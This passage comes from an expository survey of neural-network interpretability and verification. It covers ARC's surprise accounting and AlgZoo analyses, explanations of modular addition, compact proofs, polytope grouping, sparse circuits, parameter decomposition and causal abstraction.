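Even tools that can do exact analysis often postpone it. NNV generally looks for a counterexample first, then tries increasingly precise approximations, and uses exact analysis only if these fail. Similarly, *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (2024) notes that solving a probabilistic reasoning problem directly can be faster in practice than compiling it first. Compilation is worthwhile when people have many questions about the same system, but a safety check may involve only a few.

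This weakens the case for region lists more than the case for machine verification. The tools that win competitions work from the network's weights, so the list is usually unnecessary. But they produce proofs that don't require anyone to understand the network, which was the reply's main point.

### What a proof is worth without insight

A proof about a stated property of a network is valuable even if it explains nothing. An aviation authority may need to know whether a network could ever report "clear of conflict" in a head-on encounter. A persuasive account of how the network works would be a poor substitute for a reliable answer. Hatfield-Dodds accepts formal verification as one method for making AI safe and objects mainly to exaggerated claims about it.

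For example, exact methods identified the three ACAS Xu networks that violate property 3, and can produce specific encounters in which those networks give the wrong advisory. Engineers could use those encounters to correct or replace the networks, then check the new ones the same way, without knowing how any of the 45 networks reaches its decisions.

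## When does checking every region count as full understanding?

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to predict what neural networks will do from their weights, concluded that they fully understood one very small ReLU network after checking its regions one at a time. They do not think the same procedure would work for a much deeper network. Their reasons depend on a way of scoring explanations in bits.

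### Counting coincidences in a circuit

Jacob Hilton of ARC set out this method in 2024, in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. Surprise accounting measures how surprising a fact still is once someone has an explanation for it:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first part counts the things that had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to work. The second measures how surprising the fact still is to someone who accepts the explanation. A coin landing heads has one bit of surprise, and ten heads in a row have ten. A better explanation has a lower total across the two parts.

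Hilton's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The eight inputs feed two halves with seven AND or OR gates each, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

Without an explanation, each output is as unpredictable as a coin toss and takes one bit to specify, so the total is 256 bits. A brute-force proof, which checks every input, also has 256 cases.

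Three observations reduce the total. The first is that the last gate is an OR, which takes 1 bit to specify because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each of the 256 results now takes only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415, bits to specify.

Next, the NOT gates in the two halves are related. At each of the eight positions next to the inputs, exactly one half has a NOT gate. At each of the seven later positions, either both halves have one or neither does. Specifying these 15 relationships takes 15 bits. Because of them, the halves tend to give different outputs, which raises the chance of a final TRUE from 75% to about 78%.

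Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This takes 7 more bits. "Not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half is the negation of the top half. One of them is therefore always TRUE, and so is the final output.

| What the explanation includes | Bits for the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
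| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The pattern of NOT gates as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The pattern of AND and OR gates as well | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Hilton knew there was probably nothing better to find, because he had built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and then copying and negating it. About one in 8.4 million random circuits of this shape would have all 23 features.

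Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length, Wilkenfeld's measure of understanding, but the two can differ. As Hilton explains in the comments on *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the shortest description of the 256 results is a circuit that outputs TRUE without using its inputs. Surprise accounting is meant to measure how well we can explain why the original circuit always outputs TRUE, and a simpler circuit with the same outputs does not explain that.

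### ARC's criterion

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* applied surprise accounting to trained networks. ARC treats an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs, deduced from the network's weights and structure. Running the network on 10,000 random inputs and counting the correct answers would not qualify, because it assumes that the untested inputs resemble the tested ones. A mechanistic estimate can be as crude as putting accuracy at 10% for a network that has to choose between ten numbers, without looking at its weights.

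ARC says that people fully understand a network when they have a mechanistic estimate whose total surprise is at most the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Bits of optimisation measure how selective a process was. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks takes 10 bits, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Training also arrives at weights that would be very unlikely by chance, though it does not choose them from a set of random networks.

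Training can account for only a limited amount of coincidence. If training supplied 40 bits of optimisation and an explanation relies on 40 bits of coincidence, training can account for all of it. If the explanation relies on 10,000 bits, many of those coincidences probably share a cause that the explanation has missed.

The criterion allows some long lists. According to ARC, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that memorised facts, as long as no other explanation has a lower total.

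### Six regions, checked one by one

AlgZoo is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read the sequence one number at a time. At each step, every unit multiplies the new number by a weight, adds a weighted sum of all the units' outputs from the previous step, and applies the ReLU to the result. After the last number, the network scores each position with a weighted sum of the units' outputs, and it outputs the position with the highest score.

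The calculation uses the same weights at every step and has no biases. Written out step by step, it is a ReLU network with one layer per number, so it has an exact list of regions.

The smallest network that ARC analysed has two units and is trained to find the smaller of two numbers, reading x₀ and then x₁. It has ten parameters and gets about one random pair in 13,000 wrong. ARC first rescaled the units, which does not change the outputs, so that one unit receives each number with weight 1 and the other with weight −1. After the network reads x₀, only one unit is on, and the sign of x₀ determines which. After it reads x₁, the first unit, the second unit or both can be on. These two cases followed by three make six regions, ignoring the rays between them.

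In every region, the second position's score minus the first position's score is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive. The network is right if this difference is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger.

| x₀ | x₁ compared with x₀ | Units on after the second number | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | well below | second | a₀ > a₁ |
| positive | near | both | a₀ ≈ a₁ |
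| positive | well above | first | a₀ < a₁ |
| negative | well below | second | a₀ < a₁ |
| negative | near | both | a₀ ≈ a₁ |
| negative | well above | first | a₀ > a₁ |

In the first row, x₀ is positive and larger than x₁, and its coefficient is larger too, so the difference is positive, as it should be. Similar reasoning shows that the network is always right in the other three regions with unequal coefficients.

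The two remaining regions contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes. The network changes its answer where a₀x₀ = a₁x₁, which is the same line only if the coefficients are equal. ARC found that they agree to within about one part in 2¹¹ (2,048), so the angle between the two lines is tiny. Random pairs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the fraction of a full circle that lies between the lines. This is 1/(2π × 2¹¹), or about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as accurately.

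ARC's bill for this explanation has three items:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of the four weights between units is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in four of the regions
- 22 bits for the near-equality in the other two regions, at 11 bits each

The calculation leaves almost nothing unexplained, so the total is about 40 bits. ARC considers this a plausible match for the bits of optimisation, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. It is therefore "relatively comfortable" calling the result full understanding. But ARC did not measure the bits of optimisation separately. The only firm limit is the space the weights take up, which is 320 bits if each parameter has 32.

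The total number of bits also looks slightly too high. In the four regions where only one unit is on after the second number, the ratio of a₀ to a₁ is the size of one of the four weights that ARC had already compared with 1, so the second item follows from the first. Hilton says in the comments on his 2024 post that checking something already explained should not add to the total, which should therefore be about 36 bits. This doesn't change the verdict, but it shows how easily a region-by-region check can count the same fact twice.

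The analysis also let ARC write a perfect version of the network by hand, with every weight set to 1 or −1. The first position's score is x₁ − x₀ and the second's is x₀ − x₁. For the numbers 3 and 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. These formulas hold for all inputs, so the hand-built network has one linear piece, while the trained one has six. ARC's understanding therefore passes the earlier test of writing a network without training it.

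### Why the verdict does not extend to deeper networks

ARC describes its analysis of the ten-parameter network as "pretty 'brute force'" and would not draw the same conclusion about much deeper models. The number of regions would grow exponentially with depth, and checking them would take far more bits than the weights contain. Training cannot have used more bits of optimisation than the weights can hold, so the explanation would fail the criterion.

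Even a small network can exceed this limit. If each region takes at least one bit to describe and each parameter takes 32 bits, a region-by-region explanation of a network with 432 parameters fails once the network has more than 13,824 regions. Width can produce too many regions, just as depth can. The earlier one-layer network has 1,201 parameters and trillions of possible regions.

The extra bits come from treating each region's good answer as a separate coincidence, when the same few weights determine all the regions. The smallest network has only four redundant bits, but in a deep network nearly all the bits would be redundant. ARC therefore objects to a long region list both because it is long and because it leaves out why so many regions give good answers.

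### Symmetries in the 32-parameter network

The next network has four units, takes three numbers as input and gets 98.5% of random sequences right. ARC already considered it too deep for a pure brute-force explanation. The researchers instead looked for approximate symmetries in the network, which let one check replace several.

The researchers produced two mechanistic estimates of the network's accuracy, which exploit different symmetries and need different amounts of computation. They roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They think they "more-or-less" fully understand the network, though they are less sure than for the smaller one. They also used the analysis to build a better network by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

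This is the largest network in the collection that ARC believes it understands in this sense.

### Running maxima in the 432-parameter network

The third network has 16 units, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC considers it too deep for brute force, so the researchers looked for units that compute something recognisable.

They started with units 2 and 4, which receive almost nothing from the other units. At each step, unit 2 takes the sum of the two units' previous outputs. Unit 4 takes the new number, subtracts that sum and applies the ReLU. Suppose the sequence begins 3, 1, 5:

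| New number | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The sum is always the largest number so far, or 0 if every number has been negative. Unit 2 holds the previous maximum, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the new number exceeds that maximum. This explanation covers every sequence at once, however many regions the sequences fall into.

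Three more units build on this pair. Unit 7 computes the gap between the running maximum and the latest number. Units 6 and 1 compute the same gap using a maximum that leaves out one recent number. These quantities are useful for the task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC built a network by hand that uses 22 units to compute all ten "leave-one-out" maxima and is right 99% of the time.

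However, ARC could not untangle the dense connections of most of the other 11 units, even though the trained network has only 16. It also could not match most of the trained network's units to those in the hand-built network. Its descriptions of the five units are approximate, and the errors grow as the units become more complex. ARC calls its explanation incomplete because nobody has turned it into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy.

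ARC set this as an open challenge, but with an easier target than full understanding. A method has to estimate the accuracy at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat here because running the network takes so little computation. Ten thousand runs take roughly 30 million multiplications, which is trivial for a laptop, and typically give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would still consider a method that matches sampling a major research breakthrough.

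### Attempts since January 2026

Two readers took up the challenge in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One studied units 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that a simple formula closely predicts the signals these units receive from the previous step. The formula combines the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. It accounted for 99.2% of the variation, though only about 95% in some subsets. The reader fitted the formula to the network's observed activity and could only partly explain how the weights produce it.

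The other reader, Martin Keane, replaced every number except the two largest with 0, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. Disabling almost any unit sharply reduced accuracy, so the units that ARC could not explain matter. Keane then suggested that the network records positions in a spiral, with its internal state rotating from step to step and the output weights converting the angle into a position.

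When someone asked for a mechanistic estimate, Keane worked out which units are on at each step for every possible pair of positions of the two largest numbers. Once this pattern is fixed, the later steps combine into one linear formula per pair, as in a region list. Keane then analysed these formulas and found that each depends mainly on one to three combinations of the units' outputs.

This is a good use of a partial list, because the 90 pairs are few enough to compare. But the network makes no mistakes on the simplified sequences, whereas it gets 4.7% of the full ones wrong. The errors must come from the eight smaller numbers, which Keane's analysis sets to 0, so the analysis can't yet predict the network's accuracy.

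ARC had announced no solution on its blog by mid-November 2026. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk at the end of August, Hilton (2026) still described such models as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret" and recommended matching sampling as a practical intermediate goal.

ARC reorganised its research around that goal in 2025, as its *Competing with sampling* explains, and has reached it for some networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that needs neither a region list nor any runs of the network. It calculates averages, variances and similar statistics for the first layer from the distribution of the inputs, then uses them to calculate those of the next layer, and so on to the output. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for networks with four hidden layers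 of 256 units, the best versions of the method beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude.

The method relies on random weights. Training creates specific patterns that these statistics can miss, so the result does not carry over to the 432-parameter network. Depth is also a problem. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a contest to improve on the method, and its first phase used random networks with 32 layers. One participant, jamesrahenry, reported in *Predicting a network without running* that careful sampling still outperformed formulas in that phase.

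In its wider programme, ARC assumes that good explanations exist. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has one, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. If some phenomena have no good explanation, some networks may have none that meets ARC's criterion, however well people study them.

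### Problems with the criterion

The number of bits depends on which alternatives someone considers possible. Noticing the OR gate in Hilton's circuit takes 1 bit if the only options were AND and OR, but 4 bits if the designer could have chosen any of the 16 possible functions of two inputs. Hilton calls these alternatives the "reference class" and admits that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. He wrote in 2024 that the core issue "remains unresolved".

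The same problem affects trained networks. Counting 1 bit for a weight's sign assumes that positive and negative were equally likely, and counting 11 bits for a near-equality assumes something about how the coefficients would otherwise have been distributed. A different reference class could change the 40 bits for the smallest network enough to matter in a close comparison. It would hardly affect the conclusion about a list with trillions of regions, where the excess is enormous under any reasonable choice.

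The word "mechanistic" is not fully defined either. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) acknowledges this and instead offers a rule, which is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. The rule clearly excludes ordinary sampling but leaves some room for disagreement about which estimates count as mechanistic.

ARC's estimates of these networks also concern average performance on random numbers. A failure that happens once in a billion sequences changes the average by a billionth, so an explanation could omit it and still score almost perfectly, while a complete region list would include it. ARC also hopes to estimate how often a powerful AI system would do something catastrophic, which requires a separate estimate aimed at such rare failures. Hilton has suggested starting with an explanation of average performance and then adjusting it to focus on the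 rare cases.

Finally, most of the philosophical accounts discussed earlier require that a person be able to use an explanation, whereas this criterion requires only that a mechanistic estimate be accurate and economical with coincidences. In 2024, Hilton proposed having a computer search for explanations by adjusting their parameters automatically, much as training adjusts a network's weights. An explanation found this way could meet the criterion and still consist of millions of numbers that nobody can interpret. ARC accepts that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach.

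## What kinds of abstraction explain more than a list?

An abstraction describes a network in fewer or higher-level variables and still predicts what it does, exactly or within a stated error. The clearest success so far is *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which concerns networks that add two numbers from 0 to 58 and wrap around at 59, so that 50 + 20 gives 11. A computer can quickly check all 3,481 pairs of inputs, but Yip and colleagues call this exhaustive check a "null interpretation" because it gives no understanding of how the network's ReLU layer works.

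### Adding by measuring an area

The networks are transformers whose attention is fixed at a constant value. Their only nonlinear part is one layer of 512 ReLU units, so a list of regions can describe them exactly.

Earlier researchers had worked out what happens before and after the ReLU layer. The network places each number on a circle, like an hour on a dial with 59 hours. It does this at several frequencies. At frequency 12, for instance, adding 1 to a number moves its point 12 hours round the dial. The network then averages the points for the two inputs, a and b. The midpoint lies halfway between them in angle (or directly opposite, which makes no difference later), so its angle is half the sum of theirs. The ReLU layer doubles this angle. The score for each possible answer c is then proportional to

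|cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c)),

where k is the angle that corresponds to one step at the chosen frequency. The second cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

With a single frequency, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 12, an answer that is wrong by 5 scores 99.4% as much as the right one, because five steps of 12 hours make 60, just past a full turn. At frequency 18, the same wrong answer is almost opposite the right one, so its score is negative. The network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely adds the scores from four frequencies.

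Earlier researchers knew that the layer doubled the angle only because they had run it on every input. Yip and colleagues explained how it does so, using the identity

∫ max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. To check it, write θ for k(a + b)/2 + φ. The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − k(a + b − c)). The ReLU leaves only the values of θ between −π/2 and π/2, and by symmetry the integral is cos(k(a + b − c)) times the area under cos θ cos 2θ, which is 2/3.

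Adding up thin rectangles gives an estimate of the area under a curve, and each ReLU unit supplies one rectangle. A unit's incoming weights determine an angle φᵢ, and its total input is proportional to cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ). Its outgoing weight for the answer c is proportional to cos(kc + 2φᵢ). The rectangle's height is the unit's output times this weight, and the overall size of the unit's weights determines the width.

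Different sums activate different units, so the inputs fall into many regions with different affine maps. But all these maps estimate the same area, and one rule covers them, which a list of regions would not show.

The explanation requires each unit's output angle to be twice its input angle. At frequency 12, this relationship accounted for more than 99% of the variation between units. The angles were also spread fairly evenly around the circle, as they should be for the rectangles to cover the whole area. For most units, a single frequency accounted for over 96% of the variation in the unit's total and over 98% in its outgoing weights. Three numbers per unit (a frequency, an angle and a width) can therefore largely replace its 256 weights.

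Yip and colleagues trained 150 more networks from different random starting points. In 100 of the 151 networks, every unit had the same main frequency on its input and output sides. The doubling relationship fitted well at every main frequency in 78 of these, and the angles were roughly even in 54. The explanation therefore applies to many networks of this kind, but not fully to all of them.

Yip and colleagues also put a limit on the error without running the inputs. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so the gap between the curve and a rectangle is at most twice the distance from φᵢ. Adding up these maximum gaps gives a limit that does not depend on a, b or c and so holds for every input. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of units. The limit on the relative error was 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, while checking every input gave actual errors of 3% to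 5%. The limit is loose partly because rectangles overlap in some places and leave spaces in others, and they had no quick way to calculate how much these errors cancel.

The limit also does not prove that the network adds correctly. A ReLU's output is half its total plus half the absolute value of that total, and the limit covers only the absolute-value part. The other part is linear, so it can be summarised exactly.

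The explanation raised a question that checking all 3,481 answers would not have, because the answers were all correct. If a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the centre and has no angle to double. The factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)| is then close to 0, but the network still gets the sum right. Yip and colleagues found that most units also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, which raises the right answer's score in these cases.

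### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Yip and colleagues judged their explanation by how much computation it saved in proving something about the network. They took this idea from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), in which Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These transformers have attention but no ReLU layer, so they have no list of regions. The nearest equivalent is to check all 16.8 million input sequences.

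The network works by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying the number that gets the most. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so a 12 gets about 12 times as much as a 10. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers deleted the part of the attention calculation that depends on position, average accuracy stayed at about 99.9%.

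A compact proof turns such an explanation into a guarantee. It has two parts: a general argument that a certain program never overestimates the accuracy of a network of this design, and a run of that program on one network's weights. The program has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compared 102 strategies, including these four:

| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved |
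|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check simplified sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers together and assume the worst about each group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also use cheaper approximations of two parts of the network | 2 million | 28.3% |

The second strategy works because a network of this design that handles the relevant simplified sequences correctly must also handle the full sequence correctly. The third relies on the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size. The fourth saves almost no computation, because the researchers found no efficient way to handle the part of the network that copies numbers without multiplying out its matrices.

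Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network and usually gave weaker guarantees. Better analysis could strengthen a guarantee without making the proof much longer. In the third strategy, separating the average effect of one part of the network from its variation raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%. Among proofs of similar length, networks that fitted the explanation more closely tended to have better guarantees.

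The main obstacle to the proof was that small errors with no apparent structure added up. The attention calculation multiplies several matrices together, and the result has one dominant pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying leaves only small errors, but the proof must allow for them combining in the worst possible way, which gives a limit orders of magnitude larger than the real error. Multiplying the full matrices would show that the errors stay small, but the proof was supposed to avoid that computation.

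Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up. They suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour, which is also ARC's approach. Even their short proofs are long compared with the network, which has only 8,320 parameters. They also say that the proofs gave them no fundamentally new insights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to evaluate explanations, but note that nobody knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

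### Grouping the regions

A more direct way to shorten a region list is to group similar regions. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed that a network's basic units are its activation regions, which they call polytopes, and that groups of nearby regions carry its meanings. They mostly studied regions in a hidden layer's output space, where all points in a region produce the same pattern of active and inactive units in later layers.

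Since crossing a boundary usually switches only one unit, neighbouring regions tend to have similar affine maps. A network can therefore treat two inputs alike by placing them in nearby regions. Black and colleagues hoped that describing networks by groups of nearby regions would avoid two problems with describing them by units or directions. Individual units often respond to unrelated things, such as dog noses and metal poles. The effect of a direction, which is a weighted combination of units, can change as its activity gets stronger. For example, when the researchers scaled up a hidden layer's response to a picture of a cougar, the network classified the picture as a cheetah.

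They tested three predictions on an image classifier and also tested the first on the language model GPT-2. GPT-2's units have smooth activations, with no sharp switch between off and on, so the researchers used a threshold to decide which units were on.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Groups of nearby regions have a single meaning, even when a direction has several. | Most clusters of similar activity had one meaning, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA. Clustering by on-off patterns alone also produced meaningful groups. But the directions the researchers extracted mostly had one meaning too. |
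| Boundaries are denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. | The difference was small but statistically clear. It was larger in later layers and did not appear in an untrained network. |
| When hidden activity is scaled up or down, the classification changes where boundaries are dense. | This was only partly true. Boundaries were dense when activity was scaled down, but many changes happened when it was scaled up, where boundaries were sparse. |

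The results for directions weaken the case for groups of regions, because a direction is a simpler description than a collection of regions if it keeps its meaning throughout a layer. Clustering also puts each input into only one group, although a picture can contain a dog, a pole and a boat. Black and colleagues said they were not sure that the benefits of their approach outweighed its drawbacks, and that it did not yet break a network into features people could understand separately.

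A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* pointed out that every ReLU network manipulates polytopes, even one with random weights. The commenter preferred to look for meaningful directions, treating the ReLUs as steps that turn some directions into others, and asked how polytopes would help break a network into parts. The modular addition network supports this view, because its angles stay meaningful as the active units change.

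### Features and circuits

Many researchers now describe networks in terms of features. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as any representation in a model that corresponds to a concept people can understand. Strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the behaviour associated with that concept. Many features appear to be directions, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues that some models need directions that keep their meaning in every context, because the parts of these models communicate through linear operations.

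A common way to find features is to train a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a layer's activity by combining a few directions from a large dictionary. agarriga's *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* reports that sparse autoencoders explain only about 80% of the variance in a language model's activity. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* adds that a single direction gives only a partial view of a curved structure.

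A circuit is a set of connected parts that together perform a task. Circuits in ordinary networks tend to be large and tangled. To get simpler ones, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be 0 (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. On average, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

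In one task, the model had to close a piece of text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. When Gao and colleagues froze everything outside the circuit at its average activity, the model could still do the task. When they removed the circuit and kept the rest, the model performed badly.

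Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a high enough average indicates a list inside another list. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Understanding the circuit therefore let the researchers predict a failure on inputs they had not used to find it.

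These successes are limited to simple tasks, and Gao and colleagues chose circuits that looked simple for detailed study. Each circuit took about a day of a researcher's time. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and use, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models.

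### Splitting up the weights

Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun, who co-wrote the polytope paper, later turned to parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler parts. Sharkey discussed an early version in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025). *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a later version that was better at recovering known mechanisms in toy models.

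In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues then applied the approach to a language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which detects one pattern in the incoming activity and produces one pattern in response. They aimed for each input to need as few pieces as possible, and for the rest to be removable in any combination without changing the output.

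This last condition rules out a false explanation that resembles a region list. Suppose someone invents a separate set of weights for every training example, chosen only to give the right output for that example, then adds one more set so that they all sum to the original weights. Each example now needs only one set, and the outputs match perfectly. But the result is what Bushnaq and colleagues call "a giant lookup table", which someone could make without looking inside the network. The table fails their condition because keeping the weights for one example would interfere with the output for another.

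The actual decomposition had about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 were necessary at each position in a text. Many of the pieces responded to recognisable kinds of text. Together, the pieces contain between 15 million and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices they belong to, and the original matrices contain about 28 million, so the full set is not obviously shorter than the network. The description is shorter at any one position because only a few pieces are needed there.

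Using only the necessary pieces also made the model's predictions worse, to about the level the original model reached after 8% to 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues then searched for the combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal would do the most damage. Removing the combination found by a short search did moderate harm, and removing one found by a longer search changed the output drastically. They think a better decomposition could resist such removals, though they do not expect or want complete resistance.

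They also tested whether the pieces were useful for editing the model. They found one that was active when the model was about to complete an emoticon and changed it to make the model predict the letter "o" as the mouth. This worked, but retraining the model on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. The researchers acknowledge that they picked an easy case.

In another test, the researchers replaced four of the model's layers with transcoders, which imitate a layer using a dictionary of features. The transcoders degraded the model more than parameter decomposition did for the same number of active parts. But parameter decomposition no longer had a clear advantage when the researchers trained and tested both methods on the same range of goals, so the result does not settle which is better.

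### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose the task is to say, for two pairs of objects, whether both pairs match or both fail to match. One algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair does, and then compares the two answers.

If the left pair matches and the right pair does not, the output should be "no". A researcher can take the part of the network's activity that supposedly records whether the left pair matches, and replace it with the same part from a run in which the left pair did not match. Now neither pair should count as matching, so the output should change to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

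To test whether a network implements an algorithm, a researcher first needs a map that shows where the network stores each of the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm for the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer keeps all the information about the input and can produce every possible output. A complex enough map can then calculate the algorithm's variables from that information and select activity that gives the required output, so the researcher credits the network with calculations done by the map.

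Not every ReLU network meets these assumptions. The seven-region network from the first section doesn't, because it loses the exact value of x whenever x is negative. But Sutter and colleagues also found the problem in experiments. Complex maps achieved over 80% accuracy on the matching task in a network with random weights. They then tried a task in which a language model has to work out which of two people received something. Complex maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models that could not do the task, while simple linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

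Sutter and colleagues point out that their proof shows only that a suitable map exists, and that the map could be extremely overfitted. The proof does not guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Restricting researchers to linear maps avoids the general result but might miss variables that a network stores in other ways. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of this in a pretrained large language model, although there are cases in small networks.

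*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead, because some of them connect unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. A successful intervention is therefore good evidence only if the map is simple and researchers have checked for such false connections.

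### Five requirements

These cases suggest five requirements for an abstraction that explains more than a list:

1. **It is shorter than the weights.** Otherwise the weights are already the more compact description.
2. **It has a stated error.** ARC's account of running maxima in its 432-parameter network still lacks one.
3. **Its variables mean something to people.** An angle on a dial or the depth of a nested list helps a reader follow the calculation, while a weighted sum of 784 pixels usually does not.
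4. **One rule covers many regions.** Without this, an explanation can match every output and still be a lookup table.
5. **It predicts the effects of interventions.** These should include changes inside the network and inputs that researchers did not use to find the explanation.

No approach meets all five in every case:

| Approach | Shorter than the weights | Stated error | Meaningful variables | One rule for many regions | Predicts interventions |
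|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region list | no | exact | rarely | no | on inputs only |
| Area explanation of modular addition | yes | yes | yes | yes | not tested directly |
| Compact proofs | no | yes, proved | if the explanation has them | yes | partly |
| Groups of regions | unclear | no | mostly | partly | partly |
| Features and circuits in ordinary networks | for one input or task | yes | often | yes | often |
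| Parameter decomposition | for one input | yes | often | yes | partly |
| Circuits in sparse models | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, on simple tasks |
| Causal abstraction | if the algorithm is simple | yes | yes | yes | yes, if the map is simple |

Most of these approaches give up some exactness. The explanation of modular addition replaces the network's scores with an area that the scores only approximate. A compact proof is always correct, but it may guarantee only 70% accuracy for a network that is right more than 99% of the time. Grouping regions treats similar affine maps as if they were the same. Features leave part of a layer's activity unexplained, and a circuit covers only one task. Parameter decomposition can reproduce the original weights exactly, but only by including pieces that the explanation leaves out. Causal abstraction is usually tested on the network's final answer, not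 its exact scores.

Circuits in sparse models involve a different tradeoff. Researchers can trace individual weights, but only in a model they trained to be understandable, and the models people use may work differently. Gao and colleagues have tried to connect sparse models to existing ones by training them together, but their results are preliminary.

An abstraction can be exact. The rule for comparing two numbers explains the sorting network without error. But a network that has memorised arbitrary labels may have no short rule, and then no method can meet all five requirements.

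More than one explanation may meet the same criteria. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two studies of the same algorithmic task that produced apparently valid explanations of the same model but proposed contradictory mechanisms. Researchers can try to choose between such explanations by finding an intervention that should have a different result under each one.
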